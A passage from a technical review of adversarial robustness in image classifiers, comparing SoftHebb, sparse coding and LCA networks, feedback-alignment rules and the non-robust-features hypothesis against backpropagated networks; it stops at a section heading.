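The attack was PGD with 200 steps and five random restarts per image, and the attacker knew all the weights. Moraitis and colleagues increased the number of steps until adding more no longer strengthened the attack, then tuned the step size. On MNIST, the end-to-end network fell to about 50% accuracy at a budget of 16/255, a change that is hard to see. SoftHebb fell to that level at about 64/255, a quarter of the full pixel range, where the end-to-end network's accuracy was zero. On Fashion-MNIST, SoftHebb was three percentage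 points less accurate on unperturbed images, but a very small perturbation made it the more accurate of the two. SoftHebb was also more robust to random noise. Neither network had adversarial training.

When an attack makes the end-to-end network misread a 4, a person still sees a 4 in the perturbed image, even at a perturbation size of 64/255. Successful attacks on SoftHebb make the 4 resemble a 0. Moraitis and colleagues call this deflection, meaning that the attacker can only get the answer "0" by making the image look like a 0. Their evidence is a set of example images. They did not ask people to label the perturbed digits and count how often those labels matched the network's, as the definition of deflection requires.

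A fourfold difference in the tolerated budget, with a loss of less than one point of clean accuracy, is a strong result for a comparison between two undefended networks on MNIST.

### Which part of the design does the work

SoftHebb's features come from unlabelled data and stay frozen under the classifier, but the same is true of features from much simpler methods. If separating the two stages were enough to explain SoftHebb's robustness, those features should be about as robust. Moraitis and colleagues tested k-means, which sorts the images into groups and represents each group by its average image, and principal component analysis (PCA). They trained a supervised classifier on each set of features, using 100 averages, 100 components and 100 SoftHebb units.

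K-means and PCA reached only 53.64% and 28.55% clean accuracy on MNIST when their features were followed by a softmax, as in SoftHebb, which reached 91.06%. These accuracies were too far apart for a useful comparison of robustness, so Moraitis and colleagues used a ReLU instead of the softmax for K-means and PCA, which raised their accuracies to 90.61% and 82.74%. Both were still less robust than SoftHebb to noise and PGD attacks.

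Another control tested whether the softmax was responsible for SoftHebb's robustness. The control network was the original size, used a softmax instead of a ReLU in its hidden layer, and was trained with backpropagation. It reached 94.38% accuracy on MNIST and 75.90% on Fashion-MNIST, and longer training did not help. It was still clearly less robust than SoftHebb, so a softmax alone evidently does not make a network's features robust.

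Two-stage training alone therefore does not explain SoftHebb's advantage, since three encoders learned without labels and frozen under a supervised head differed in robustness. Moraitis and colleagues conclude that the particular features matter, and they are probably right, but SoftHebb and the K-means control also differed in their activation functions. SoftHebb used a softmax and K-means a ReLU. Their features are similar. At equilibrium, a SoftHebb weight vector is the average of a group of images, scaled to length 1, and a K-means centre is also the average of a group of images, though the two methods divide the data differently. The advantage could come from combining averaged features with a softmax, and neither control separates the effects of the two. The test with K-means and PCA also used 100 units instead of 2,000 and compared them only with SoftHebb, so it doesn't show whether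 K-means features are more or less robust than backpropagated ones.

### How far the deep version scales

Stacking these layers does not work without further changes. In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) found that adding a second fully connected SoftHebb layer lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 43.9% to 32.9%. Their single-layer accuracies are also lower than those Moraitis and colleagues reported in the original paper. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, they report 75.14%, compared with 87.46% in the original. This large a gap suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings.

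The deep version of SoftHebb uses convolutional layers, in which each unit looks at a small patch and the same weights are applied across the whole image. Each layer has four times as many units as the one before, at half the resolution. The learning rule also changes, so that the most active unit follows the original SoftHebb update and all the others follow it with the sign reversed. Each layer trains on a single pass through the training images, then stays fixed while the next layer trains. A linear classifier, trained with labels, takes the last layer's output.

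| Dataset | Hidden layers | Deep SoftHebb | Backpropagation, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | 99.35% | 99.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 80.31% | 83.97% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 76.23% | 74.51% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 27.3% | Not run |

These are good results for a rule with no error signal. SoftHebb wins on STL-10 with the help of that dataset's many unlabelled images. Part of the accuracy comes from the architecture, since the same networks with untrained random weights reached 68.2% on STL-10 and 14.0% on ImageNet. Self-supervised encoders trained with backpropagation are much more accurate. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR reaches 91.5% on STL-10 and 76.5% on ImageNet.

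Journé and colleagues cite the single-layer network's robustness as a reason to be interested in SoftHebb, but they did not attack the deep network. They used PGD only to draw the pattern that most excites a given unit. It isn't safe to assume that the robustness carries over, because it may have depended on using the learned features together with the softmax. In the single-layer network, the softmax is part of the path from the image to the decision. The deep network uses it only to compute weight updates. To produce the output it passes on, each layer instead subtracts its average activity, sets negative values to zero and raises the rest to a power.

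### Later rules, and how much they use labels

Work since then has used words such as "robust" and "unsupervised" for rather different things. *Activation Learning by Local Competitions* is one example. In Zhou's rule, every unit in the layer contributes to the term that holds the weights back:

Δwᵢⱼ = η · yⱼ · (xᵢ − Σₖ yₖ · wᵢₖ)

The sum is the layer's reconstruction of input i, so each unit learns only from what the layer has not yet captured. The rule needs no labels, but to classify, Zhou includes the label in the network's input and then finds the label that makes the top layer most active. With 600 labelled MNIST images, this gave an error of 9.74%, against 16.17% for backpropagation. The method is local but supervised, with no frozen encoder or separate head. Zhou expects it to resist adversarial attacks better than backpropagation does, but any such advantage could not come from the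 absence of labels, because the method uses them.

*Neuromodulation via Krotov-Hopfield Improves Accuracy and Robustness of RBMs* (Tambaş, Subaşı and Kabakçıoğlu, 2025) adds a Krotov–Hopfield update between the ordinary training steps of a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). An RBM has one visible and one hidden layer and learns the probability distribution of its inputs. Its hidden units have no connections to each other, so several of them often learn nearly the same feature. The added update is meant to make them compete. With 500 hidden units, the best MNIST accuracy rose from 95.8% to 97.0%.

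In the title, "robustness" means that training depends less on the random starting weights and overfits less. Tambaş and colleagues show that competition makes features more varied, but they report no adversarial test, so whether it also makes them harder to attack remains open. Neither kind of machine in the study is a two-stage network. The machines that reconstruct images are unsupervised, and the ones that classify are a variant that learns images and labels together.

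The closest follow-up to the SoftHebb experiment is Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch's *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, from March 2026. Their hidden layers use the same update as Zhou's but receive only images, without labels, so the feature stage is unsupervised. The output layer does need labels, and learns by making small random changes to its own weights and favouring those that lower the loss. Both stages learn during the same passes through the data, so the features are not frozen before the classifier is trained, but this makes little difference because no signal from the output layer reaches the hidden layers.

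For the attack experiments, Inoue and colleagues restricted all the networks to non-negative weights to model excitatory neurons. With this restriction and a head trained by backpropagation, clean accuracy on MNIST was 94.20% for their rule, 97.98% for Krotov and Hopfield's and 94.47% for full backpropagation. Inoue and colleagues then attacked the networks with the single-step fast gradient sign method and 40-step PGD. The fully backpropagated network lost accuracy quickly under both attacks. The accuracy of Inoue and colleagues' network stayed nearly level under PGD up to a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), then declined steadily.

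Accuracy with Krotov and Hopfield's features fell slowly under the single-step attack and then sharply under PGD. This bears directly on the suggestion about blank pixels at the edge of the image, since a local rule learned these features without labels and they still failed against an attack of ordinary strength. The restriction may have harmed them more than the others, because it removes the negative weights that the push away from the runner-up produces, so this is not quite a test of the original network. Still, the result agrees with the K-means and PCA controls. Inoue and colleagues attribute the difference to their units storing the central strokes that many versions of a digit share, whereas Krotov and Hopfield's store whole images. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on looking at the weights. No experiment varied how much of the digit a unit stores and measured the effect.

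### When the attack follows the wrong gradient

All of these results assume that PGD found perturbations close to the worst ones. Gradient obfuscation makes a network appear robust because the attack followed uninformative gradients. The familiar causes are vanishing or exploding gradients, functions with many small jumps, and randomness in the network. Lin and Sengupta (2025) identified another cause, specific to some local learning rules, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*.

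One study of spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses over time, compared backpropagation with three alternatives. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards, and real neurons have no known way of doing this. Feedback alignment sends the error back through fixed random matrices instead. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through a random matrix. In the local-error method, each layer has its own loss, computed by using a random matrix to turn the layer's activity into class scores and comparing those scores with the label.

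An attacker who computes a gradient using such a network's backward pass may get the output of its training rule, which can involve random matrices, instead of the true gradient. For example, an attacker might want to lower the score of a classifier that computes x₁ − x₂. The true gradient is (1, −1), so the attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂, each by ε, and the score falls by 2ε. If the backward pass uses the random values (1, 1) instead, the attacker lowers both inputs by ε and the score doesn't change. The classifier looks robust, although it is as fragile as before. With more inputs, a random direction usually has some effect, but a weak one. For 784 pixels with weights of equal size, the right signs shift the score by 784 units, while random signs typically shift it by about 28, the square root of 784.

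Lin and Sengupta showed the effect by replacing the true weights in the backward pass with random matrices, one layer at a time. The single-step attack weakened with each replacement until four layers had random matrices. To remedy this, they copied the trained weights into a second network with the same layout and an ordinary backward pass, computed the perturbation there, and applied it to the original network.

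Under the naive attack, the locally trained networks looked more robust than backpropagated ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and recordings of hand gestures, most of all on CIFAR-10. The attack through the copied weights did much more damage on all three datasets, and Lin and Sengupta conclude that the earlier resilience was largely an artefact. In spiking networks, the naive attack could also have been weakened by the smooth approximation that the attacker has to use because a pulse has no usable derivative. But the same thing happened in networks without spikes, which need no approximation, so the naive attack was weak because of the random matrices.

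Even the corrected attack was not especially strong. It used PGD with three steps of 0.07 each. On CIFAR-10, a single step exceeds the largest budget tested, 16/255 (about 0.063), so the attack could not make fine adjustments. On MNIST, three steps from the original image cover at most 0.21, so the attack could not reach the largest budget, 96/255 (about 0.38). A better-tuned attack might well have lowered the scores further.

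### Whether SoftHebb has the same problem

SoftHebb does not share this fault. Feedback alignment and related rules are supervised. They use labels but send the error back by a different route, and the attack was flawed because it followed that route. SoftHebb's hidden layer learns without an error signal or feedback matrices, so its training rule has no backward pass that an attack could reuse. Moraitis and colleagues describe a white-box attack that uses the loss and actual weights of each network. Because Lin and Sengupta's result concerns supervised rules, it tells us little about learning without labels, but it is a reason to be suspicious of untested robustness claims for local rules.

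Competition between units can also hide gradients. In a hard winner-take-all layer, a small change to the image usually leaves the winner the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The leaderboard network that keeps only its most active units lost more than half of its measured robust accuracy to a more intensive attack. SoftHebb's competition is much gentler. MNIST pixels are never negative, and neither are averages of them, so uₖ lies between 0 and 1 once the weights have settled. With a base of 1,000 and equal biases, the strongest unit is then at most 1,000 times as active as the weakest, and the gradient should pass through. The attacks also eventually succeed by drawing recognisable digits, which would be unlikely if they were following noise. Both points suggest that the competition isn't hiding gradients, but a second kind of attack is still needed because the gradient of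 the cross-entropy loss on top of the head can still round to zero, as Croce and Hein found in other networks.

Moraitis and colleagues attacked SoftHebb only with PGD and did not try perturbations computed on the end-to-end network. If those perturbations reduced SoftHebb's accuracy more than perturbations computed from its own gradients, that would be a clear sign of gradient obfuscation. AutoAttack would largely settle the question, since it does not rely on cross-entropy gradients alone. It would also be practical to run, because a single-layer SoftHebb network is small, deterministic and needs no inner optimisation loop.

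The robustness comparison also does not account for differences in clean accuracy. SoftHebb is less accurate than a backpropagated network by 0.85 points on MNIST and 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, and an engineer could trade the same amount of accuracy for robustness in the backpropagated network through stronger regularisation or some adversarial training. Lower accuracy alone does not produce robustness, since the softmax network trained by backpropagation was both less accurate and less robust than SoftHebb. But a fair test would compare SoftHebb with the most robust backpropagated network that still reaches 97.80% on MNIST, and this has not been done.

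The gap in image size is the hardest to close. The single layer classifies only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack, which leaves little robustness to measure. The deep version reaches 80.31%, and Journé and colleagues have already trained a network of the same architecture with backpropagation, which reaches 83.97%. Attacking both networks with AutoAttack at several small perturbation budgets would test local features on colour photographs for the first time in this line of work. It would also show whether the robustness persists without the softmax.

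## Sparse coding features with a trained classifier on top

The units of a single-layer SoftHebb network compete once per image, through a softmax. In sparse coding, the units inhibit one another repeatedly until they settle on a small active set whose features together reconstruct the image. As in SoftHebb, the features are learned from unlabelled data. A classifier is then trained with labels on the units' settled activities. Researchers have run adversarial attacks on these networks using colour images and video as well as digits.

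### How the network finds a code

A sparse code describes an image x as a weighted sum of features. The features φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the columns of a matrix Φ, called the dictionary, and each has length 1. The code a lists how much of each feature to use. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, use the code that minimises

E = ½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ, with every aₖ ≥ 0

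The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each unit of activity, so the code includes a feature only if using it reduces the error by more than the added penalty.

No single matrix multiplication gives this minimum. The locally competitive algorithm (LCA), which Rozell and colleagues proposed in 2008, finds it with a network that has one neuron per feature. Neuron k has an internal state uₖ that changes over time:

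τ · duₖ/dt = φₖ · x − Σₙ (φₖ · φₙ) aₙ − uₖ, summing over all n other than k

aₖ = max(uₖ − λ, 0)

The image raises the neuron's state to the extent that it matches φₖ. Every other active neuron lowers that state in proportion to the overlap between their features, so neurons that could account for the same part of the image suppress each other. The last term makes the state decay, and the constant τ sets how fast the state changes.

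Once the network has settled, each feature changes by Δφₖ = η · aₖ · (x − Φa). This has the same form as Zhou's rule, except that the activities come from the competition. The update uses no labels and no error from a later layer.

### How rivals bend a neuron's response

Suppose the dictionary has two features, φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap is 0.6. Let λ = 0.1. The table compares the settled code with the output of a ReLU layer that has the same weights and threshold but no inhibition.

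| Input | ReLU layer | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0) |
| (1, 0.05) | (0.9, 0.54) | (0.9, 0) |
| (1, 0.45) | (0.9, 0.86) | (0.6, 0.5) |

The first input is exactly φ₁. It activates both ReLU units, because the features overlap. In the sparse code, the first neuron accounts for most of the image and keeps the second inactive. A small change perpendicular to φ₁ has no effect on the sparse code. A larger one activates the second neuron, which lowers the first neuron's activation from 0.9 to 0.6, while the first ReLU unit stays at 0.9.

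A neuron's iso-response surface is the set of inputs that produce the same response. For the first ReLU unit, the surface for a response of 0.9 is a straight line on which the first coordinate equals 1. For the sparse coding neuron, the line bends away from the origin. When the second coordinate is 0.45, the first must be 1.3 to produce a response of 0.9. Paiton and colleagues measured such curves for 100 neurons, in 600 two-dimensional slices each, in LCA networks trained on patches of natural photographs. Nearly all the curves bent outward, and they bent more in networks with more neurons per pixel.

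An attacker following the gradient moves at right angles to these surfaces. To raise the first ReLU unit's activation from the input (1, 0.45), the attacker increases only the first coordinate. To raise the first sparse coding neuron's activation, the attacker also subtracts 0.75 from the second coordinate for every 1 added to the first, until the second neuron's activation reaches zero at about (1.53, 0.05). By then the input looks much more like φ₁. Paiton and colleagues therefore predicted that the changes made by attacks on an LCA network would have to contain the features they activate, and so would look meaningful to a person.

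The argument concerns the direction of the attack and, as Paiton and colleagues acknowledge, does not directly address its size. In this example, the sparse coding neuron is easier to move than the ReLU unit. From (1, 0.45), raising its activation by 0.1 takes an input change of length 0.08, compared with 0.1 for the ReLU unit. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a whole classifier becomes more robust.

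### The matched comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Paiton and colleagues trained an LCA layer without labels, then trained a classifier on its activities with labels. The control was a fully connected network with leaky ReLUs, trained with labels throughout. Each pair had the same number of trainable weights. The two-layer networks had a linear head on the first layer, and the three-layer networks had a hidden layer of 512 units in between. For CIFAR-10, they converted the images to greyscale and cropped them to 28 × 28 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. Paiton and colleagues report these clean accuracies:

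| Dataset | Layers | First-layer neurons | With LCA | Without LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | 768 | 98.45% | 98.40% |
| MNIST | 2 | 1,568 | 98.76% | 98.04% |
| MNIST | 3 | 768 | 98.58% | 98.10% |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,568 | 98.60% | 98.16% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 2 | 1,568 | 56% | 61% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 2 | 3,136 | 59% | 62% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 3 | 1,568 | 68% | 71% |
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 | 3 | 3,136 | 69% | 70% |

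The attack had no limit on how much it could change an image in total. For each of the 10,000 test images, the attacker picked a wrong label at random and changed the pixels in steps of 0.005, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network assigned that label 90% confidence. Paiton and colleagues then measured the mean squared difference between the original and altered images, with a larger difference indicating greater robustness.

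A confidence threshold is a fair stopping point only if confidence means the same thing in both networks. With two classes, 90% confidence requires the winning score to lead by about 2.2. Halving all of a network's scores would raise the required lead to about 4.4 on the original scale. Paiton and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores until confidence matched accuracy about equally well in the two networks of each pair.

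In all but one of the comparisons, the attack had to change the image more, on average, when the first layer was an LCA layer. Paiton and colleagues present the distances as box plots and do not give a single ratio. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with three layers than with two. They take the effect of depth as support for the view that an ordinary classifier adds its own weaknesses. A wider first layer did not increase the advantage, although the theory suggests it should. They suspect that their layers were still too narrow, since the surfaces of a network with ten times as many neurons as pixels bend much more than those of networks with two or four times as many.

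The altered images partly supported the prediction about direction. On MNIST, an attack that turned a 1 into a 3 produced an image resembling a 3, and the target digit was usually easier to recognise in attacks on the LCA networks. On CIFAR-10, the changes did not resemble anything recognisable. As with SoftHebb, this evidence consists of example images.

### What the matching leaves open

On MNIST, the LCA networks were slightly more accurate than their controls, so their robustness advantage did not come from sacrificing clean accuracy, as SoftHebb's may have. Because the controls were matched, size and overconfidence are also unlikely explanations. On CIFAR-10, the LCA networks were one to five points less accurate, which makes that comparison harder to interpret.

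Even a perfect match would not show that removing labels made the difference, because an LCA layer differs in how it computes its output as well as in how it learns its weights. To separate the two, one could keep the learned dictionary, replace the competition with a single ReLU pass, train a new classifier and repeat the attack. Paiton and colleagues made a similar comparison for selectivity. With identical weights, LCA neurons responded strongly to fewer natural image patches than linear neurons did, and those patches matched the neurons' features more closely. They did not attack a classifier built on the linear version. They credit the competition for the robustness, and their explanation does not depend on how the network learned its weights. If they are right, a dictionary trained with labels could also benefit from competition.

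The attack is also harder to run on an LCA network. The attacker has to differentiate through every step of the settling process, and a silent neuron contributes no gradient. At the input (1, 0) in the example above, an attacker trying to activate the second neuron gets no indication from the gradient that adding slightly more than 0.05 to the second coordinate would work. An attack that misses such shortcuts finds a larger perturbation than necessary. Paiton and colleagues checked the gradients by hand. They also repeated the MNIST test on the smallest pair of networks with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which penalises the size of the perturbation, and got nearly the same results. These checks are useful, but both attacks rely on gradients and could miss the same shortcuts.

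Paiton and colleagues also did not measure the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision, which robust accuracy depends on. A network could change its decision after a tiny perturbation but need a large one to reach the 90% threshold for confidence in the wrong answer.

### Overlapping features make the code sensitive

Some theory favours sparse coding. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves that, under suitable conditions, a bounded perturbation cannot increase the number of active features beyond a set limit. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that such guarantees rely on a dictionary with low mutual coherence, meaning that no two features overlap much.

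Dictionaries learned from images can violate this condition. Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, show that when an image changes along the difference between two active features, the code changes by 1/√(1 − φ₁ · φ₂) times as much as the image. An overlap (φ₁ · φ₂) of 0.6 gives a factor of 1.6, and 0.9 gives 3.2. On MNIST, they found active pairs with overlaps above 0.5. The features in such a pair often looked like slightly shifted copies of the same stroke, so warping the digit slightly was enough to change the code.

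When an MNIST image was changed very slightly, its sparse code responded most to a warp, less to a step towards another image, and least to random noise. In the hidden layer of a network trained with labels, the step towards another image had more effect than the warp, as one would want in a digit classifier. A linear classifier trained on many labelled examples did better on sparse codes than on raw pixels, but no better than on the output of a random network.

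A classifier can be robust even when its code is sensitive. If the head gives two shifted copies of a stroke the same weight, a rise in one copy's activation and an equal fall in the other's cancel out. Luther and Seung ran no adversarial attack, so their results do not contradict those of Paiton and colleagues, but they weaken the idea that sparse coding is inherently stable and suggest that robustness depends a good deal on the head.

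### A front end for colour images

In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) built a defence for full-colour CIFAR-10 images. They learned 500 features of 4 × 4 pixel patches without labels, using a sparse coding objective, and froze them. To avoid the computation that settling requires, their network compares each patch with all 500 features in one pass and keeps the 15 largest matches. It then discards any below a threshold and replaces the rest with a fixed positive or negative value, depending on their sign.

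The threshold is three times the largest shift that the attacker can cause in a match. An attacker can therefore switch a feature on or off if it is near the threshold or the cut-off for the top 15, but can never turn a positive value into a negative one. A decoder and a ResNet-32 classifier take the resulting code as input and are trained together on labelled data, so most of the network is an ordinary supervised one.

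The table gives the lower figure where Bakiskan and colleagues ran two attacks. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes.

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.6 | ℓ1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.66% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 42.03% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES | 75.17% | 42.87% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
| Sparse front end | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

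An accuracy of 37.33% at 8/255 is unusually high for a network trained only on clean images. The comparison under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks somewhat favors the front end, because the other two networks were trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

The ℓ∞ accuracy could also fall further under stronger attacks. The code's true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so Bakiskan and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. Accuracy under this attack was 57.13% with a single run of 1,000 steps, 46.89% with 10 random starts of 40 steps each, and 38.43% with 100 starts. Letting gradients flow through the 30 largest matches, so that the attack accounted for features about to enter the code, lowered it to 37.33%. Because the result depends so much on the starting point, the gradient is probably a poor guide, and more starts might find more errors. An attack that estimates gradients by changing one pixel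 at a time succeeded on only 7% of images, because such small changes rarely alter the code. The network has no comparable leaderboard score because RobustBench would exclude it for its zero gradients.

In his thesis, *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Bakiskan reports that adversarial training still gives the best measured robustness. His later networks add Hebbian terms for individual layers to an end-to-end labelled loss, so they no longer separate feature learning from classification.

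### Attacks with full knowledge of the sparse layer

The most direct challenge came from *LCANets* (2022), by Michael Teti and colleagues, who had expected sparse coding to help. The paper puts a convolutional LCA layer in front of a standard image network. On CIFAR-10 and two video datasets, these networks had competitive accuracy on clean inputs and handled corruptions such as noise much better than standard networks did. They also held up fairly well against an attacker who could only query them, but they were "not very robust" when the attacker knew the LCA layer and could differentiate through it.

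Teti argues that earlier attackers had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer, and often computed their perturbations on a standard network. He lists Paiton and colleagues among these earlier studies, which seems unfair, since they describe a gradient attack on the LCA network itself. The results can both be right, because Paiton and colleagues expected a single LCA layer to help less with deeper classifiers and more complicated data, and the LCANet experiments involve both. Paiton and colleagues' own gain was already smaller on greyscale CIFAR-10, and in larger networks the LCA layer gave little protection against a fully informed attacker.

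Some benefit remained when LCA was combined with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks were significantly more robust with an LCA layer in front than without one. *LCANETS++* (Dibbo, Moore and colleagues, 2023) puts LCA in several layers of an audio classifier and reports more robustness than with one LCA layer or none, including under PGD. Each added layer makes the network slower, and *WARP-LCA* (2024) still describes the computation needed for inference as a significant challenge. Transferred attacks also remain a common test. For example, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them on language models with inserted sparse layers.

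### Sparsity without competition

Two studies change sparsity without adding an LCA layer. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares ordinary principal component analysis with a sparse version in which each component uses only a few pixels. Both methods learn without labels and compute their features in one linear step. A component of length 1 might use a single pixel with a weight of 1, or 100 pixels with weights of 0.1. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the value of the first component changes by at most ε and the value of the second by as much as 10ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the maximum change is the same for both, so any advantage must come from how the components combine or from the classifier head.

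On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a small nonlinear classifier lost accuracy more slowly under attack with sparse components than with ordinary ones. Neither encoder used labels or competition, so the difference must come from the features.

Sparsity may also help when features are learned with labels. *MeanSparse* (2024) takes a trained network with 51.56% robust accuracy and suppresses small deviations of its features from their averages. Robust accuracy was between 53.56% and 55.26% against an attack adapted to this change, depending on the strength of the suppression, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

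## Whether fragile features come from training with labels

The SoftHebb and sparse coding experiments changed other things about the networks besides the use of labels. Another group of experiments keeps standard networks and alters the training images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used such experiments to support the theory that networks are fragile because they rely on non-robust features. Supervised training rewards only accuracy, so a dog's ears and a texture too faint for people to see lower the loss equally if they predict "dog" equally well. But an attacker can change the texture without visibly changing the dog.

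Ilyas and colleagues used labels in all their main experiments, so they did not test whether encoders trained without labels learn fewer fragile features.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Ilyas and colleagues call it ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

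E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst perturbation δ within the budget:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with the minimum over all allowed δ

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push its second average below zero, so that it points to the wrong class. In the invented example with features A and B, a shift of 0.2 lowers B's average from 0.96 to −0.96 but A's only from 0.71 to 0.64. Ordinary training favours B because it uses only the first average, while adversarial training uses the second, which is higher for A.

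### Training on images that look mislabelled

To show that real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset of images with labels that look wrong. For example, they might perturb a photograph of a dog slightly until an ordinarily trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat", even though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

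| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. In the random version, a perturbation towards "cat" might also slightly strengthen the robust features of cats, and the network could learn from those. The fixed version rules this out. If every dog is labelled "cat", for example, a network that relies on visible shapes will call real dogs cats and score below chance. The 43.7% must therefore come from fragile patterns in the perturbations. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* supports this by analysing networks with one hidden layer, where even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the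 class to learn from.

Some perturbations contain nothing to learn, though. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% accuracy with random classes and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then used a method from Preetum Nakkiran to make perturbations that fool one network but not copies of it trained from different starting weights. Training on these gave only 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy.

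Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations adversarial bugs because they exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. At a budget of 3/255, about 40% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network barely changed the copies' outputs, but at 8/255 almost none did. Non-robust features therefore seem to explain most attacks at the usual budget, but not all attacks at smaller ones.

### Filtering the features in a dataset

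Ilyas and colleagues also tried to build one dataset with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They started from a randomly chosen image and changed its pixels by gradient descent until a reference network gave it nearly the same features as a target image:

min ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖

Here x is the target, xᵣ is the new image, and g is the reference network up to the layer before the head. The new image gets the target's label. Because the starting image was random, only features that the reference network uses should connect the new image to its label. An adversarially trained reference network produces the robust dataset, and an ordinary one produces the non-robust dataset.

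Crawford and colleagues repeated this experiment too, and measured robust accuracy with a 100-step PGD attack:

| Training images | Training method | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original | Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Non-robust | Ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, which supports the idea that fragility depends on the features available in the data. The advantage disappeared at 8/255, and Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned fragile features again. When they used this network as the reference for a further dataset, the new images looked more like the non-robust images than the robust ones. Networks trained with labels in the ordinary way can apparently learn fragile patterns even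 from data designed to exclude them.

### The same datasets without labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful to encoders that learn without labels. A pattern can predict a label without having anything to do with the object. For example, if someone stamps a meaningless mark on every training photograph of a cat, a supervised network will learn the mark. Li and colleagues reasoned that a real feature of cats should be useful under several training methods.

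They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with supervised networks as the references. They then trained four kinds of encoder on each version:

- a supervised encoder;
- a contrastive encoder (SimCLR), which matches altered views of an image and also learns to tell them apart from other images;
- a masked-image encoder (MAE), which fills in hidden patches;
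- a diffusion encoder (DDPM), which learns to restore images corrupted by noise.

Li and colleagues froze each encoder, trained a linear probe on the same altered images, and measured its accuracy on natural photographs. Relative usefulness is this accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on natural images, so a value of 1 means the altered images work as well as the originals. Random guessing gives a relative usefulness of at least 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

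| Encoder | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked-image | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Li and colleagues also report the worst score across the four methods for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet they give 0.672 and 0.134, although the lowest individual scores in their table are 0.691 and 0.074. With either set of figures, the non-robust images worked well for the supervised encoder and badly for the others. The robust images also came from a supervised reference network, yet they worked with all four methods, so the source of the features cannot fully explain the difference.

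Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method, which goes slightly beyond what their experiment shows. The robust images could change without limit during construction, so their visible content could come to match the label. The non-robust CIFAR-10 images could change only by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, so each remained a photograph of one class with a faint pattern for another.

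A supervised network has to learn the faint pattern because nothing else predicts the label. An encoder trained without labels can do well at its task by representing the visible photograph. The low scores are good evidence that label-free training does not push an encoder to learn these patterns when stronger ones are present, but weaker evidence that the patterns contain no real information about the class.

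### Encoders trained without labels still fail under attack

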